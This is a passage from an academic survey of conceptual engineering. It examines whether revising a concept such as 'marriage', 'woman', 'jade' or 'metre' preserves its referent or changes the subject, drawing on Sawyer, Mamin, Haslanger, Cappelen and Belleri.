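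The Schroeters' account also lets them answer Cappelen's claim that reference is inscrutable. He thinks the processes that fix what our words refer to are too messy and unsystematic for us to understand. If he were right, nobody could have good grounds for saying that a revised definition describes the old referent. The Schroeters hold that, on any acceptable theory of concepts, competent thinkers can get closer to the truth about what they are thinking of, given enough information and reflection. Their own theory meets this requirement because it takes the referent to be what we would arrive at by using an ideal version of our methods of self-correction. Someone who studies the history and point of calling actions free is using those methods, so she can make progress in working out what "free" refers to.

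This reply works only if interpretation fixes reference, which Cappelen need not accept. It also doesn't make reference easy to discover. The Schroeters say they offer no algorithm for settling which interests matter most, and much of the disagreement about "free will" is over that question.

### Mamin on replaced concepts with a common referent

Sawyer and the Schroeters think a concept can survive a radical change in what people believe. Mamin, in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, argues that concepts are ways of thinking, so revising one means replacing it. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" express different concepts although they apply to the same figures. Likewise, people who think that only a man and a woman can marry have a different concept of marriage from people who don't. Mamin compares revision to the melting of a glacier. Our thinking persists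 through the change, as the glacier does, while one concept replaces another, as one state of the glacier replaces another.

The subject can stay the same because two concepts can have the same referent. Mamin departs from the usual terminology by using "extension" for what people pick out when they apply a concept and "referent" for what the concept is about, which they may grasp only in part. People once excluded rape within marriage from the extension of their concept of rape. If we want to say that those acts were still rape, the old concept and ours must share a referent, which people at the time picked out imperfectly.

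Mamin identifies the common referent by adapting the theory of chains of meaning, which the philosopher of science Andreas Bartels developed for physics. Bartels (1995) holds that concepts from successive theories have the same referent if the newer concept embeds the older one. Roughly, this means the older concept can stand in for the newer one where the older one's conditions of application approximately hold. For example, Newton's formula for momentum is mv, and Einstein's is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where m is mass, v is speed and c is the speed of light. For a body moving at one per cent of the speed of light, the two results differ by about one part in 20,000. Mamin says that Newton's concept of mass does not apply to black holes and Einstein's does, so the concepts differ. But Newtonians got so much right about the mass of ordinary bodies that we can say they were already referring to what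 we call mass.

In Mamin's account, then, M takes the old concept C₁ and the new one C₂:

R = the extension of C₂, provided that C₁ is embedded in C₂.

This R is only our best approximation of the ideal referent, which is what the concept used in a perfect theory would pick out. Later replacements may bring us closer to it.

The old concept of "fish" works well enough for nearly everything a fishmonger sells, so the zoologists' concept arguably embeds it. If so, the sailor of 1700 was referring to the cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, and wrongly counted whales among them. But Carnap's alternative, the exact concept that kept the whales and seals, would embed the old concept at least as well. Mamin says that it is a question of fact which concept provides the common referent, and that a theory of revision can't answer it. Experiments can favour Einstein's theory over Newton's, but they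 can't favour one of Carnap's concepts in the same way, since both are exact and neither is false.

It is also unclear whether the later concept *makes* something the referent or only helps us to recognise it. Mamin rejects the first option. Einstein's followers did not decide what mass should be and then assign it to Newton, and this is supposed to be the difference from Ball's view. But then something else already connected Newton's word with mass, and Mamin does not say what. (Whether it is circular to judge this from the later standpoint is a further question.)

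Mamin would deny continuity between "phlogiston" and "oxygen", because the concept of oxygen does not embed that of phlogiston. At most, the two concepts had similar roles in explaining combustion. Mamin also assumes that marriage exists as a social kind independently of our concepts of it, and accepts that without this assumption there would be no common referent to look for.

### Mamin's objections to Haslanger and Sawyer

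In her 2020 papers, Haslanger argues that a concept can remain the same while we improve it. Sometimes we merely learn to draw finer distinctions among the things it covers. A vet and a dog owner share the concept of a dog, but the vet can answer more detailed questions. Mamin replies that a child would count an animal that only looks like a dog as a dog and a vet would not, so the finer understanding has changed what falls under the concept. Mamin finds it hard to see how the vet's concept could be finer if the two agreed about every possible animal. That seems mistaken, because a vet could agree with a child about which animals are dogs and still distinguish many more diseases and breeds. Mamin makes a better point about poverty. When we learn that it takes different forms at different ages, we have simply learned something about poverty, and Haslanger gives no clear test for when such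 a lesson improves a concept.

Haslanger also thinks a concept can persist while its content changes. Her example is the metre, which scientists have redefined several times, slightly altering its length. Mamin answers that a room of five metres by four still measures five by four after a redefinition. Most people continue to think of a metre partly as whatever length the experts say it is. Mamin says that someone whose work is precise enough to be affected has a new concept, because that person's way of thinking about the metre has changed. The argument relies on treating concepts as ways of thinking, and Mamin acknowledges that Haslanger rejects this view.

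Against Sawyer, Mamin argues that the line between "meat" and "marriage" is not fixed. Mamin imagines vegetarians who want "meat" to mean food in general again, so that animal flesh will seem less important, and butchers who oppose them. They would keep arguing about whether apples are meat even after learning that they use the word differently. Mamin concludes that whether people share a subject depends on their interests and can't depend on a persisting concept. But as Mamin describes it, this argument is about what "meat" *should* mean. Sawyer can agree that the two sides share that subject and still say that older speakers who called apples meat were not talking about animal flesh.

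### When past use was divided

In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the stone people called jade was two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Suppose that past use of the word was evenly divided between them, and someone now proposes to define jade as nephrite. Would it follow that jadeite was never jade?

Sawyer discusses a less balanced case, in which a few pieces of fool's gold are mixed in with the samples of gold. People in this case still have the concept of gold, but she says it is unclear that their concept would have been of gold if the samples had not been mostly gold. By the same reasoning, earlier speakers had no concept of nephrite in particular. They may have had a concept of some broader property that both minerals share, but causal contact with the stones does not determine which property that was. Either way, the new definition does not describe what they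 were thinking about.

The Schroeters would ask what people wanted the word "jade" for. If they wanted a tough stone to carve and polish, the word covers both nephrite and jadeite. If they wanted to keep track of a single mineral, two interpretations are equally good, and the Schroeters would divide the practice, perhaps between workshops that used mostly nephrite and workshops that used mostly jadeite. Some uses would fit neither part. The Schroeters describe a similar problem for a man who once saw Pavarotti floating in a lake. Someone secretly moves him to Twin Earth, where he sees Pavarotti's double floating in a pool. His memory is about one singer and his new belief is about the other. When he concludes that Pavarotti is doing the same thing again, his thought has no definite content. A carver who had handled both stones and remarked that jade is always hard to cut might be in the same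 position.

Mamin starts from the present concept. Today "jade" covers both nephrite and jadeite, so on this account earlier speakers were referring to both. But if mineralogists had kept the word for nephrite alone, their concept would also have embedded the old one fairly well, and the same reasoning would have made nephrite the common referent. Mamin holds that the facts decide between rival successor concepts. In this case, though, mineralogists could know everything about both stones and still be free to apply "jade" to both or only to nephrite, so their decision would settle what earlier speakers had been talking about, much as Ball says.

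## Views that defend revision without keeping the referent

Several defenders of revision accept that a revised word may refer to something new. Mineralogists who decided to keep "jade" for nephrite alone, for example, could say that they were narrowing the word and that their predecessors had been right to call jadeite jade too. These defenders then either look for another link between the old question and the new answer or argue that the revision does not need one.

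### Haslanger on two kinds of amelioration

In 2005 and 2006 Haslanger argued that a revised analysis can describe what a word already refers to. She later came to think that some revisions change a concept's content. In *How Not to Change the Subject* (2019), she calls this semantic amelioration and distinguishes it from epistemic amelioration, in which people improve their grasp of the content. By content she means something close to intension. The content of "dog", for example, is all the actual and possible dogs.

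Her main example of the epistemic kind is Asha, a visitor to the United States. In spring Asha goes to Massachusetts, where she loves the pink blossom of the redbuds. In summer she goes to Kentucky, where she likes to sit in the shade of a spicewood. One afternoon a friend joins her under a spicewood and remarks on the wonderful shade of the redbud. Asha realises that redbuds *are* spicewoods, and that both names refer to the species *Cercis canadensis*.

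But what did Asha believe before, when she thought they were different trees? She can't have believed that a species was different from itself. Haslanger answers with a table adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Let w₁ be the actual world. Let w₂ be a possible world in which people use "spicewood" for another species that looks like the redbud in summer, which Haslanger invents and calls *Cercis kentuckiense*. The table shows what "spicewood" refers to:

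| | describing w₁ | describing w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **if the facts of w₁ fix the referent** | *Cercis canadensis* | *Cercis canadensis* |
| **if the facts of w₂ fix the referent** | *Cercis kentuckiense* | *Cercis kentuckiense* |

The two entries in each row are the same because a word that refers to a species refers to that species whichever world we use it to describe. Asha thought she was in w₂, so she thought the bottom row was correct. She learned from her friend's remark that the top row had been correct all along. Her beliefs changed but the referent of "spicewood" didn't, so M(U₁, W) = M(U₂, W). Epistemic amelioration therefore preserves reference.

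Haslanger illustrates semantic amelioration with the metre. Suppose people first define it by a stick that is exactly 39 inches long. Most people have no access to the stick, so they switch to a physical phenomenon that gives a length of 39.3701 inches. Haslanger thinks we can reasonably say that the concept of a metre survived the switch while its content changed. She adds that people have in fact redefined the metre at least six times since 1798.

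In her story, the referent clearly changes. A running track of 3,900 inches is exactly 100 metres long by the stick, but after the switch it is about 37 inches short of 100 metres. Yet whoever measured it before the switch made no mistake.

So semantic amelioration is not a reference-preserving reply to the change-of-subject objection. It is easy to confuse with one, because Haslanger defends both and holds in both cases that the subject can stay the same. But here M(U₁, W) and M(U₂, W) are different, and something other than the referent has to provide the continuity. (Haslanger and Yablo (2022), in *Amelioration as Course Correction*, suggest that amelioration need not change meaning at all if we think of words as things that evolve, rather like songs.)

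### The same function with a different referent

Haslanger answers that the concept keeps its function. She identifies a concept's function by the part it plays in a larger system, as a physiologist might identify the heart's function as pumping blood in the circulatory system. The relevant system depends on what one wants to explain.

Haslanger's example is marriage. For a long time, people in the West assumed that the law, the church and the neighbours would all count the same couples as married. Then some same-sex couples began to live as married couples, and their communities treated them as married before the law did. Haslanger suggests that "marriage" may at first have referred only to unions of a man and a woman, and that people later saw that a wider group of couples mattered more for managing intimacy and bringing up children. If they then applied the word to the wider group, it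 still expressed the same concept, because the new group took the old group's place in the social system. Haslanger offers this as a coherent story without insisting that it happened.

*How Not to Not Change the Subject* objects that a concept's content depends on its function, so the content can't change while the function stays the same. Suppose the function of the concept of marriage is to pick out a certain intimate relationship between two people. Same-sex couples could always have that relationship, so the concept should always have applied to them. But according to the paper, it was false before 2015 that same-sex couples could marry in the United States. (This is simplified, since Massachusetts had allowed it from 2004.) So the function must have changed along with the content. If a concept's function makes it the concept it is, Americans replaced their concept of marriage in 2015.

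The metre shows what is wrong with this argument. A unit of length gives people a common standard, but that function doesn't determine whether the unit should be 39 inches long or 39.3701. A concept's content also depends on history, law and the examples people started from, so it can serve the concept's function badly. Similarly, a smoke alarm that misses smouldering fires is still a device for detecting fires, and it remains one after someone fits a better sensor.

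But the example also creates a difficulty for Haslanger. The yard gives people a common standard of length too, yet it is a different unit from the metre, so sharing a function is not enough for sharing a subject. Presumably the old and new concepts also need a common history, which makes it less clear how much the function contributes.

*How Not to Not Change the Subject* proposes to repair Haslanger's view with Amie Thomasson's idea of a proper function, which the paper explains as what a concept does best and the reason the concept lasted. The proper function of the concept of marriage would be to pick out a certain relationship between two people. Excluding same-sex couples would be an accidental function, which the concept could lose without ceasing to exist. But an opponent of same-sex marriage will say that the proper function was to join a man and a woman. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying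 the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, observes that people with different religious and political views often disagree about this sort of thing.

Belleri also argues that we can describe a concept's function in more or less detail. Haslanger says that the concept of a family helps people handle information about domestic life, including intimacy, raising children and passing on property. On that description, the concept had the same function in 1952 as in 2019. But if we say that in 1952 it tracked domestic life *within a system centred on heterosexual marriage*, its function has changed. Belleri thinks the evidence about language, law and institutions doesn't favour either description.

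Some functions are specific enough to be useful, though. In *Conceptual engineering: when do we need it?*, Thomasson (2021) compares words to tools and discusses the concept of death, which people use to decide when to stop medical treatment, hold a funeral and settle an inheritance. Artificial respiration and organ transplants mean that the concept must now be much more precise to serve these purposes well. A new definition might count some patients as dead whom the old one left undecided or counted as alive, but doctors and families would still need the concept for the same decisions.

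Cappelen doubts that words have functions of this kind. He says that "freedom" is useful for talking about freedom, and that beyond that people use the word to promote, disparage or make fun of freedom. Haslanger reports Thomasson's reply that not every use of a thing gives it a function. For example, opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver doesn't make the screwdriver a tin opener.

In *Variance Theses in Ontology and Metaethics*, Eklund applies a similar idea to knowledge. Philosophers generally agree that knowledge is more than justified true belief. But people could use the concept of justified true belief to evaluate one another's beliefs, much as they now use the concept of knowledge. Eklund suggests that the concept of justified true belief could therefore count as *a* knowledge concept, even though it applies to different cases. This explains why someone interested in knowledge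 might also care about justified true belief.

Function also can't set the limits of acceptable revision, because some functions are bad. Koch points out that a concept may have lasted because it helped people oppress others, and an engineer should then remove that function. Even Michael Prinzing, who defends continuity of function, accepts that we sometimes need to change the subject.

### Cappelen's topics

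Cappelen, too, thinks people may want to revise a word's function. He thinks "family" could acquire a slightly different function while everyone went on talking about families. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, he argues that it is a mistake to look for any one feature that stays the same throughout a revision. A tree or a society lasts because its stages are causally connected, and he thinks topics last in the same way.

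Cappelen's view is unusual because he also claims that people who disagree about whether they are still on topic can partly settle the question by arguing about it, and that the answer can vary with the interests of whoever is interpreting them.

He uses both history and interests to answer a case from Sawyer, in which a word for a race applied to nobody until people redefined it in social terms. He takes "Latino" as the word and conjectures that the topic survives because most speakers had much the same people in mind before and after the revision. If someone redefined "Latino" to cover only blue-eyed Finns, almost everyone would say that the topic had changed. But he thinks even the social definition would change the topic in a medical discussion of failed attempts to find a biological category.

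The conjecture is plausible and resembles Haslanger's earlier appeal to paradigm cases. But Haslanger used the paradigms to argue that the referent stayed the same, while Cappelen needs them only to explain why people regard the discussion as continuous. Sundell objects that this explanation doesn't show that earlier and later speakers contradict each other. Cappelen answers that theorists who care only about exact semantic content have no special authority, and that most people care about other disagreements, which people have even gone to war over.

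Belleri describes a case in which the exact content matters to everyone. Suppose a United Nations report and a US Department of Justice report both state that a prisoner was tortured. The UN defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The department's definition requires pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. The prisoner suffered organ failure, so both reports are true, and in one sense they say the same thing. But if he had suffered severely without such an injury, he would have counted as tortured under the UN's definition but not the department's. A journalist has good reason to point this out, and telling her that both reports are about torture would not help her much.

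Cappelen can reply that the journalist is interpreting the reports with different interests. That is consistent with his view, but it means that a philosopher who says she has kept to the topic can be right for one audience and wrong for another.

*Conceptual Change in Perspective* locates the continuity in what speakers are trying to do. It argues that speakers with incompatible accounts of something take each other to be saying the same thing when they are trying to understand it correctly. This account fits scientists arguing about atoms better than it fits people choosing a unit of length.

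### Control over meaning

Cappelen doubts that conceptual engineers who want to change a word's referent can do so. What a word refers to depends partly on how people introduced it and passed it on, which nobody can now change. It also depends on billions of uses by people who want different things. Even if we knew all these facts, we wouldn't know how they combine to give the word its referent. He thinks a language as widely spoken as English would collapse if it were easy to change.

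Cappelen thinks conceptual engineers can still assess words and propose improvements, but can't control whether a proposal takes hold. He doesn't conclude from this that they are wasting their time. He compares their work to teaching, where he can't control how much his students get out of his lectures.

Haslanger agrees that philosophers don't control the process, and says that articles in philosophy journals don't change what ordinary words mean. But philosophers can join social movements, which do change how people classify one another. In *Going On, Not in the Same Way*, she mentions that laws, oral contraception and feminist books have all helped change gender. Thomasson rejects more of Cappelen's picture. We ordinarily think that we know what "desk" means, that many of us don't know what "muniment" means, and that historians of language can follow how meanings change. She thinks a theory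 on which meaning is deeply hidden is itself a proposal about how to use the word "meaning", and an unhelpful one for this purpose.

Reference-preserving replies avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to change what a word refers to, but they need evidence about what it refers to now.

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave a word's public meaning alone. As Thomasson notes, Mark Pinder argues that conceptual engineering can work largely at the level of speaker-meaning, which is what a person means by a word on an occasion, rather than what the word means in the language. For example, a lecturer can tell her audience that by "knowledge" she will mean true belief from a reliable process, and they will understand her regardless of the word's history. If others find her usage helpful, they can adopt it, and she has done something useful even if the word's meaning in English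 never changes.

This answers the worry about control well, but it doesn't establish continuity of subject. Jackson's philosopher, who announced what he would mean by "free action", also changed only his speaker-meaning. The lecturer still has to explain why a sceptic should care about knowledge in her sense.

### When a change of subject does no harm

Someone revising a concept may not need to show that the subject is the same. Huetter Almerigi (2024), in *Do you value topic continuity*, asks why it should matter that we are still talking about the same thing after a revision. Koch thinks it usually doesn't. In his example, two philosophers, Andy and David, persuade their community to use "belief" so that it also covers information people store on devices within easy reach. Another philosopher, Susan, then convinces everybody of a theory of concepts which implies that Andy and David have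 replaced the old concept and changed the topic. Koch thinks Andy and David's arguments for using the new concept would lose no force, because what mattered was that people should use it.

A real example is Kate Manne's account of misogyny. On the usual understanding, misogyny is a trait of individuals who hate women, or at least feel hostile to women in general. Manne uses the word for the hostile social forces that girls and women face and that serve to enforce a patriarchal order. A character trait and a social force are so different that Koch doubts the two uses share a topic. But Manne's proposal is still worthwhile if she has picked out something we need to think about. Whether to keep the word is a separate question that depends partly on the risk of confusion and the emotional force the word already has.

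Koch is right that being new doesn't make a good concept bad. But Andy and David may also have wanted to refute people who denied that an address in a notebook could be one of its owner's beliefs. If Susan is right, Andy and David haven't refuted these people, who were using the old concept and may have been right about it. Changing the subject doesn't weaken the case for adopting the new concept, but it can undermine the claim to have corrected the old view.

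Belleri's 2021 paper responds to the change-of-subject objection by looking at what the person asking the question wanted. In what she calls a semantically conservative inquiry, the words have to keep their meanings. If a child asks whether fish lay eggs, the answer should use "fish" as people now use it. In a semantically progressive inquiry, those asking are open to revising the words. The astronomers who asked in 2006 what a planet is, for example, didn't want the definition they already had.

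Belleri thinks the objection is serious for conservative inquiries but much less so for progressive ones. A progressive inquiry can change its subject and still be a single inquiry, because its stages share the goal of answering the original question. She recommends stating at the start that an inquiry is progressive, for instance by asking what marriage is "where the semantics of 'marriage' is open to revision".

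This works well for the astronomers, who agreed to look for a new definition, but less well when people disagree about what kind of inquiry they are in. Strawson's puzzled philosopher wanted to know about the concept he already had and never agreed to let anyone revise it. The goal of answering the original question also may not hold the inquiry together, because a question whose main word has changed its meaning may be a different question. Belleri admits this and says we have to judge case by case. She thinks we have to drop a question such as "Is phlogiston toxic?" once we learn that there is no phlogiston.

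### Which projects need the same referent

Defenders of revision therefore face a trade-off. If the referent stays the same, the engineer has only corrected a belief about it. Changing the referent does alter the word, but the engineer then needs some other reason to say that the new answer bears on the old question. Which position is better depends on the purpose of the revision.

A revision meant to show that earlier speakers were wrong must keep the same referent. Mamin holds that some projects require strict sameness of subject matter, and the case of rape within marriage shows why. If "rape", in its ordinary rather than its legal use, came to include such acts only later, then neighbours who told a woman in 1950 that her husband couldn't have raped her spoke truly, even if the earlier and later concepts share a function or topic.

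Revisions that set a standard for the future need much less. People who redefine the metre or the moment of death want a rule that works, and they have no reason to say that anyone who followed the old one was mistaken. The same is true of "lunch", which once meant a light meal at any time of day or night. Haslanger mentions that this change made life easier, because a friend invited to lunch now knows roughly when to come. Manne's account of misogyny also belongs here, as long as its purpose is to draw attention to a social force and not to show that earlier writers misunderstood the word.

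Revision may change what "marriage" refers to in its legal sense but not in its social sense. A clerk in Texas who told two women in 1990 that they could not legally marry was reporting the law correctly, and a later change in the law didn't make her wrong. But suppose the women had lived together for twenty years and brought up children, and a neighbour said that they weren't *really* married, regardless of the law. If "marriage" in its social sense already referred to relationships like theirs, the neighbour was mistaken. If the word came to include them only later, the neighbour was right at the time, and one can say only that people should have been using a better concept.

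Haslanger's definition of "woman" raises the same issue. In *Going On, Not in the Same Way* she accepts that her 2000 definition wrongly excluded some women, including some whom others prevent from living openly as women. She still thinks it may capture what the dominant use of the word tracked in the United States, and she regards that use as exclusionary. If the definition did describe the existing referent correctly, a more inclusive concept would have to change the referent. The exclusion may be a good reason to do so. But if a trans woman says that people were mistaken in 1990 when they denied that she was a woman, her claim is about what the word referred to then, and semantic amelioration can't make it true.

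## Whether the reply begs the question

If a trans woman says that people were wrong in 1990 to deny that she was a woman, an opponent will ask how anyone could know what "woman" referred to then. If the only reason offered is that the new definition is right, the argument begs the question, because it assumes what the opponent doubts.

Critics can argue in three ways that the reply begs the question. They can say that the defender chose the sample cases to fit the revision (selection), that whoever won the debate could have claimed to have been right all along (hindsight), or that the defender uses a looser notion of sameness of subject than the objector meant (strictness).

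### Paradigms and errors

On objective type externalism, a word's paradigm cases determine what it refers to, so we have to say which cases those are. Haslanger uses an example from MIT to show how difficult this can be. An "incomplete" is a provisional grade for a student who has not finished a course, and the rule requires the student to have submitted 80 per cent of the work. Suppose that lecturers often give incompletes to students who have submitted less, and that each thinks the others generally follow the rule.

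Hard-nosed lecturers will say that the 80 per cent rule defines what an incomplete is, and that their colleagues gave the other incompletes in error. Accommodating lecturers will say that an incomplete is whatever lecturers give to students who have done some of the work but not all of it. Suppose that lecturers gave fifty incompletes last year, twenty of them to students who had done less than 80 per cent of the work. The hard-nosed lecturers count thirty paradigms and twenty errors, and find that the paradigms are all students who have done at least 80 per cent. The accommodating lecturers count fifty paradigms, and find only that all these students have done part of the work. Both groups have followed the rule about types correctly, and each has ended up with the definition it started with.

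Haslanger herself says that such conflicts may depend on how we distinguish paradigms from errors. The proof that a revision preserves reference requires the paradigms P to stay the same when the description D changes. If people use D to decide what goes into P, a change in D can change P, and the proof fails.

The risk is greater for race and gender. Haslanger says that choosing the paradigms for a social term, as well as working out what they have in common, may take sophisticated social theory. If the same theory is used to select the paradigms and to revise the definition, it is no surprise that the two fit. Take a trans woman who had lived as a woman for thirty years by 1990. The two sides disagree about exactly this question, whether she belongs on a list of paradigm women from that year.

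The best answer is that we can often identify the paradigms before anyone proposes the revision. People in 1750 did not choose their examples of water to suit modern chemistry. People in 1990 could have listed women they knew, such as their mothers and neighbours, and both sides of today's debate would accept nearly everyone on the list. The defender can leave out any disputed cases.

Leaving out the disputed cases removes the circularity from the choice of paradigms, but it also removes much of the information. Without the disputed incompletes, we have thirty students who have all done at least 80 per cent of the work, and so have all done part of it. We can't tell from these students which of the two conditions the word "incomplete" refers to. The undisputed women of 1990 likewise share both anatomy and, if Haslanger is right about society, a social position. So the selection charge comes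 up again when the defender chooses the relevant type.

### Reference magnets

Haslanger tentatively suggested that a word refers by default to the most objective type its paradigms share. This resembles David Lewis's reference magnetism, which Eklund (2023), in *Possible Limits of Conceptual Engineering*, explains as the idea that some things are intrinsically more eligible to be meant than others. If the way people use a word leaves open whether it means F or G, and F is more eligible, the word means F.

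The standard illustration is the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone first examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a sample of emeralds can't show whether "green" stands for green or for grue. According to Lewis, it stands for green because green is the more natural property. If naturalness does help fix reference in this way, the philosopher doesn't get to choose the relevant type, and so can't choose it to suit a revision.

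Eklund instead asks whether magnetism limits the concepts we can adopt. He thinks it doesn't, because use can override it. For example, we can mean grue by "grue" if we define the word carefully enough. He adds that when we replace an everyday concept with a better one, we arguably move to a more eligible meaning.

That remark helps the reply less than it may seem to, because magnetism doesn't tell us how far earlier use had fixed the word's meaning. If earlier use left both meanings open, magnetism implies that the word already had the more eligible one, so the revision preserved its referent. But if earlier use had overridden magnetism and given the word the less eligible meaning, the revision changed the referent.

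Magnetism may also count against a proposed revision. For "woman", the most eligible type could well be biological. A defender who appeals to magnetism when it supports her revision, and to social practice when it doesn't, is choosing the rule M to get the result she wants.

How much this matters depends on how many candidate meanings there are. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) argues that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, since nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to them, but that this doesn't normally make it indeterminate what the terms refer to. *Meaning spaces* connects the stability of reference with whether the candidate meanings are sparse or dense. Gold has 79 protons, and no element lies between it and platinum, with 78, or mercury, with 80, so people can be quite careless about their samples and still refer to gold. But a university could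 require students to have done 80 per cent of the work, or 79, or 75, and each rule would define a slightly different kind of incomplete grade. The selection charge is therefore weak for the chemical elements and much stronger for institutions.

### A condition for both sides

The objector also needs a rule for what determines reference. Someone who argues that "fish" must have changed its referent because people used to apply it to whales assumes that people's beliefs, or how they applied the word, determined what it referred to. Semantic externalists deny this, so an objector who has no further argument for it is begging the question. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* makes a similar point about the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a change of theory involves a change in what scientific terms refer to. The paper argues that the reference of such terms can change, but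 that defenders of Kuhn's thesis have not conclusively established it.

How much the defender has to prove depends on what she is claiming. The change-of-subject objection assumes that changing a word's accepted definition changes its intension. To resist this as a general premise, she needs only a reasonable account of reference on which the intension *could* stay the same. But if she says that people in 1950 were wrong to deny that a man could rape his wife, she has to show that "rape" actually referred to such acts then, not just that it could have.

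An argument that a revised definition describes the old referent is not circular if the defender can justify both the rule M and the paradigms, including the relevant sort of type, on grounds that do not mention the favoured revision. One way to check this is to ask whether someone who rejected the revision could still accept those grounds.

Putnam's argument about water meets the condition. People take back "this is water" when the glass turns out to hold gin, and an observer could have noticed this in 1750 without knowing any chemistry. An accommodating lecturer could also meet it by showing that established practice at her university generally overrides the written rules, such as those on late essays and missed seminars. She would not meet it by saying that the 80 per cent rule is too harsh on students who fall ill, which may be an excellent reason to change the rule but isn't evidence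 about what "incomplete" means now.

Meeting the condition gives the opponent something to assess besides the revision itself, though it doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true, since independent grounds can be mistaken. Haslanger's original appeal to existing paradigms can meet the condition, but her 2006 suggestion that ameliorative analysis might adjust the paradigms cannot, at least where the paradigms are adjusted because the new concept would be more just. The Schroeters fall in between. They ask which interests have sustained a practice, and historians can investigate that independently, but they also ask which interests matter most, and a defender may be inclined to choose the ones that favour her revision.

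Pragmatists may doubt that anyone can meet the condition in the disputes that matter most. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms because everyone accepts that botanists know which trees are which. But the two sides in the dispute over whether trans women are women don't accept the same experts, and choosing the experts would largely settle the dispute. On this view, externalism strengthens Strawson's challenge. People who argue about gender are trying to work out how to live together, but the externalist treats them as searching for a fact that was already there, in order to fit their dispute to a theory of reference.

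The point about experts is a good reason to be suspicious when a theorist claims to know what everybody else has been talking about, but it doesn't show that there was no fact about what they were talking about. Nobody in 1750 was an expert on the composition of water, yet on Putnam's account the word "water" still referred to H2O. Externalism also allows people to argue about how to live. They may decide that they need a concept with a different referent, and adopt one openly.

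### Hindsight

Suppose the lecturers at MIT vote next year on what an incomplete should be. Whether the supporters of the 80 per cent rule or the accommodating lecturers win, the winners can say that their view captures what incompletes were all along. Their being able to say this therefore gives nobody a reason to vote either way.

We can put this in terms of probability. Let E be some piece of evidence, and let A and B be rival accounts of what a word meant. E supports A over B only if

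P(E | A) / P(E | B) > 1,

that is, only if we would expect E more strongly if A were true than if B were. If E is just that the winners can say "all along", both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use temporal externalism to win an argument. Jackman can defend his rule M with cases that have nothing to do with marriage or gender, such as Wilson's islanders, so M meets the condition. But on his view U includes later use, so an advocate has to assume that people will accept her definition, and an opponent who expects them to reject it has no reason to grant that.

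The charge doesn't refute temporal externalism, though. Later use might help to fix earlier meaning even if nobody could appeal to this during the debate. Ball expects advocates to persuade people with arguments about marriage, not by predicting that they will win.

Mamin's account is also open to the charge of begging the question, because it establishes the common referent from the later standpoint. If two rival concepts would both embed the old one, the supporters of each could claim to have found its referent. Haslanger's original reply and Sawyer's are much less open to the charge, because the paradigms, or the causal contact with examples, came before the new definition. On their views, everyone could adopt a definition and still be wrong, so its acceptance wouldn't show that it captures what the term referred to all along.

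Philosophers of science face the same difficulty with theories that scientists may yet replace. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, wants a way to tell whether a term refers while its theory is still in use, because we can't rely on current theories to judge past ones if ours may turn out to be just as mistaken. Galileo, for example, used "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies near the ground fall. Candidates for this cause, described at different scales, include a property of the falling bodies, a force between them and the Earth, the curvature of space-time, and a collection of gravitons, the particles that some physicists think carry gravity.

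Rivat proposes that we accept that a term refers only if we can specify its referent within the range of conditions under which the theory makes accurate predictions. A theory that is accurate only for stones dropped from towers presumably gives us no way to specify gravitons. This test meets the condition well, because we can measure how accurate a theory is without knowing what will replace it. It is harder to see how to apply the test to "marriage", since it's unclear what would count as an accurate prediction.

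### Strict and loose subject matter

Belleri (2024), in *'You're changing the subject'*, argues that both sides exploit an ambiguity in the phrase "subject matter". Suppose Sia and Pia each say "The leaves are green", but Sia has olive-green in mind and Pia has laurel-green. Loosely speaking, both are talking about the leaves being green, in whatever shade, but strictly speaking, only Sia is talking about the leaves being olive-green. Which way of speaking is appropriate depends on our purposes. Somebody who wants greenery for a balcony doesn't care about the shade, but it could matter a great deal to somebody testing Sia's ability to recognise colours.

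Belleri thinks debates about revision get stuck in the same way. A defender points to something that stays the same, such as a topic, a function or a referent, and says the subject has not changed. The objector can then describe the subject more precisely and say it has. Neither can show that the other's notion of subject matter is illegitimate. The objector could make the debate fairer by specifying a notion at the start, though they might then disagree indefinitely about which notion matters. For now, Belleri thinks conceptual engineers may dismiss the objection in its current form, as long as they are prepared to deal with the misunderstandings that revisions can cause.

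This is a fair criticism of defenders who rely on topics or functions, because they admit that the intension may have changed but say that the subject can stay the same. It works less well against someone who says that the *referent* is the same.

Belleri imagines Paul, who thinks that only a man and a woman can marry, and Saul, who thinks that same-sex couples can marry too. She takes the strict subject matter of "John and Mary are married" to be a set of possible situations, and she assigns a different set to each man's use of the sentence. But an externalist will say that both men use "married" for the same relationship, and that Paul is wrong about who can enter it. In that case both are talking about the same set of situations, so they share a strict subject matter as well as a loose one. Assigning them different sets therefore assumes that the externalist is wrong.

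Belleri also has an argument that doesn't depend on this assumption. Suppose that "marriage" referred to the same social kind in the 1950s and in 2022. In the 1950s people thought of that kind as supporting a patriarchal order in which all couples were heterosexual, and by 2022 many people no longer did. She asks why these ways of thinking shouldn't count as part of what the concept was about.

One can use "subject" so strictly that people with different beliefs about something are discussing different subjects. But then Burge's patient and his doctor were not discussing the same subject, since they had different beliefs about arthritis, and chemists changed the subject when they discovered what water is made of. The doctor still answered the patient's question. Strawson's complaint was that changing the subject leaves the original question unanswered, and that no longer follows if "subject"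 is used this strictly.

The strictness charge therefore succeeds against Cappelen's topics and against appeals to a shared function, if their defenders claim to have answered the exact question someone asked. It fails against a defender who has independent evidence that the referent is the same. Sawyer is a special case because she accepts that a revised definition changes a word's intension. A critic who is strict about *words* can therefore say that the subject has changed, and Sawyer has to answer that the question was about what people were thinking of.

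### Whale oil in New York

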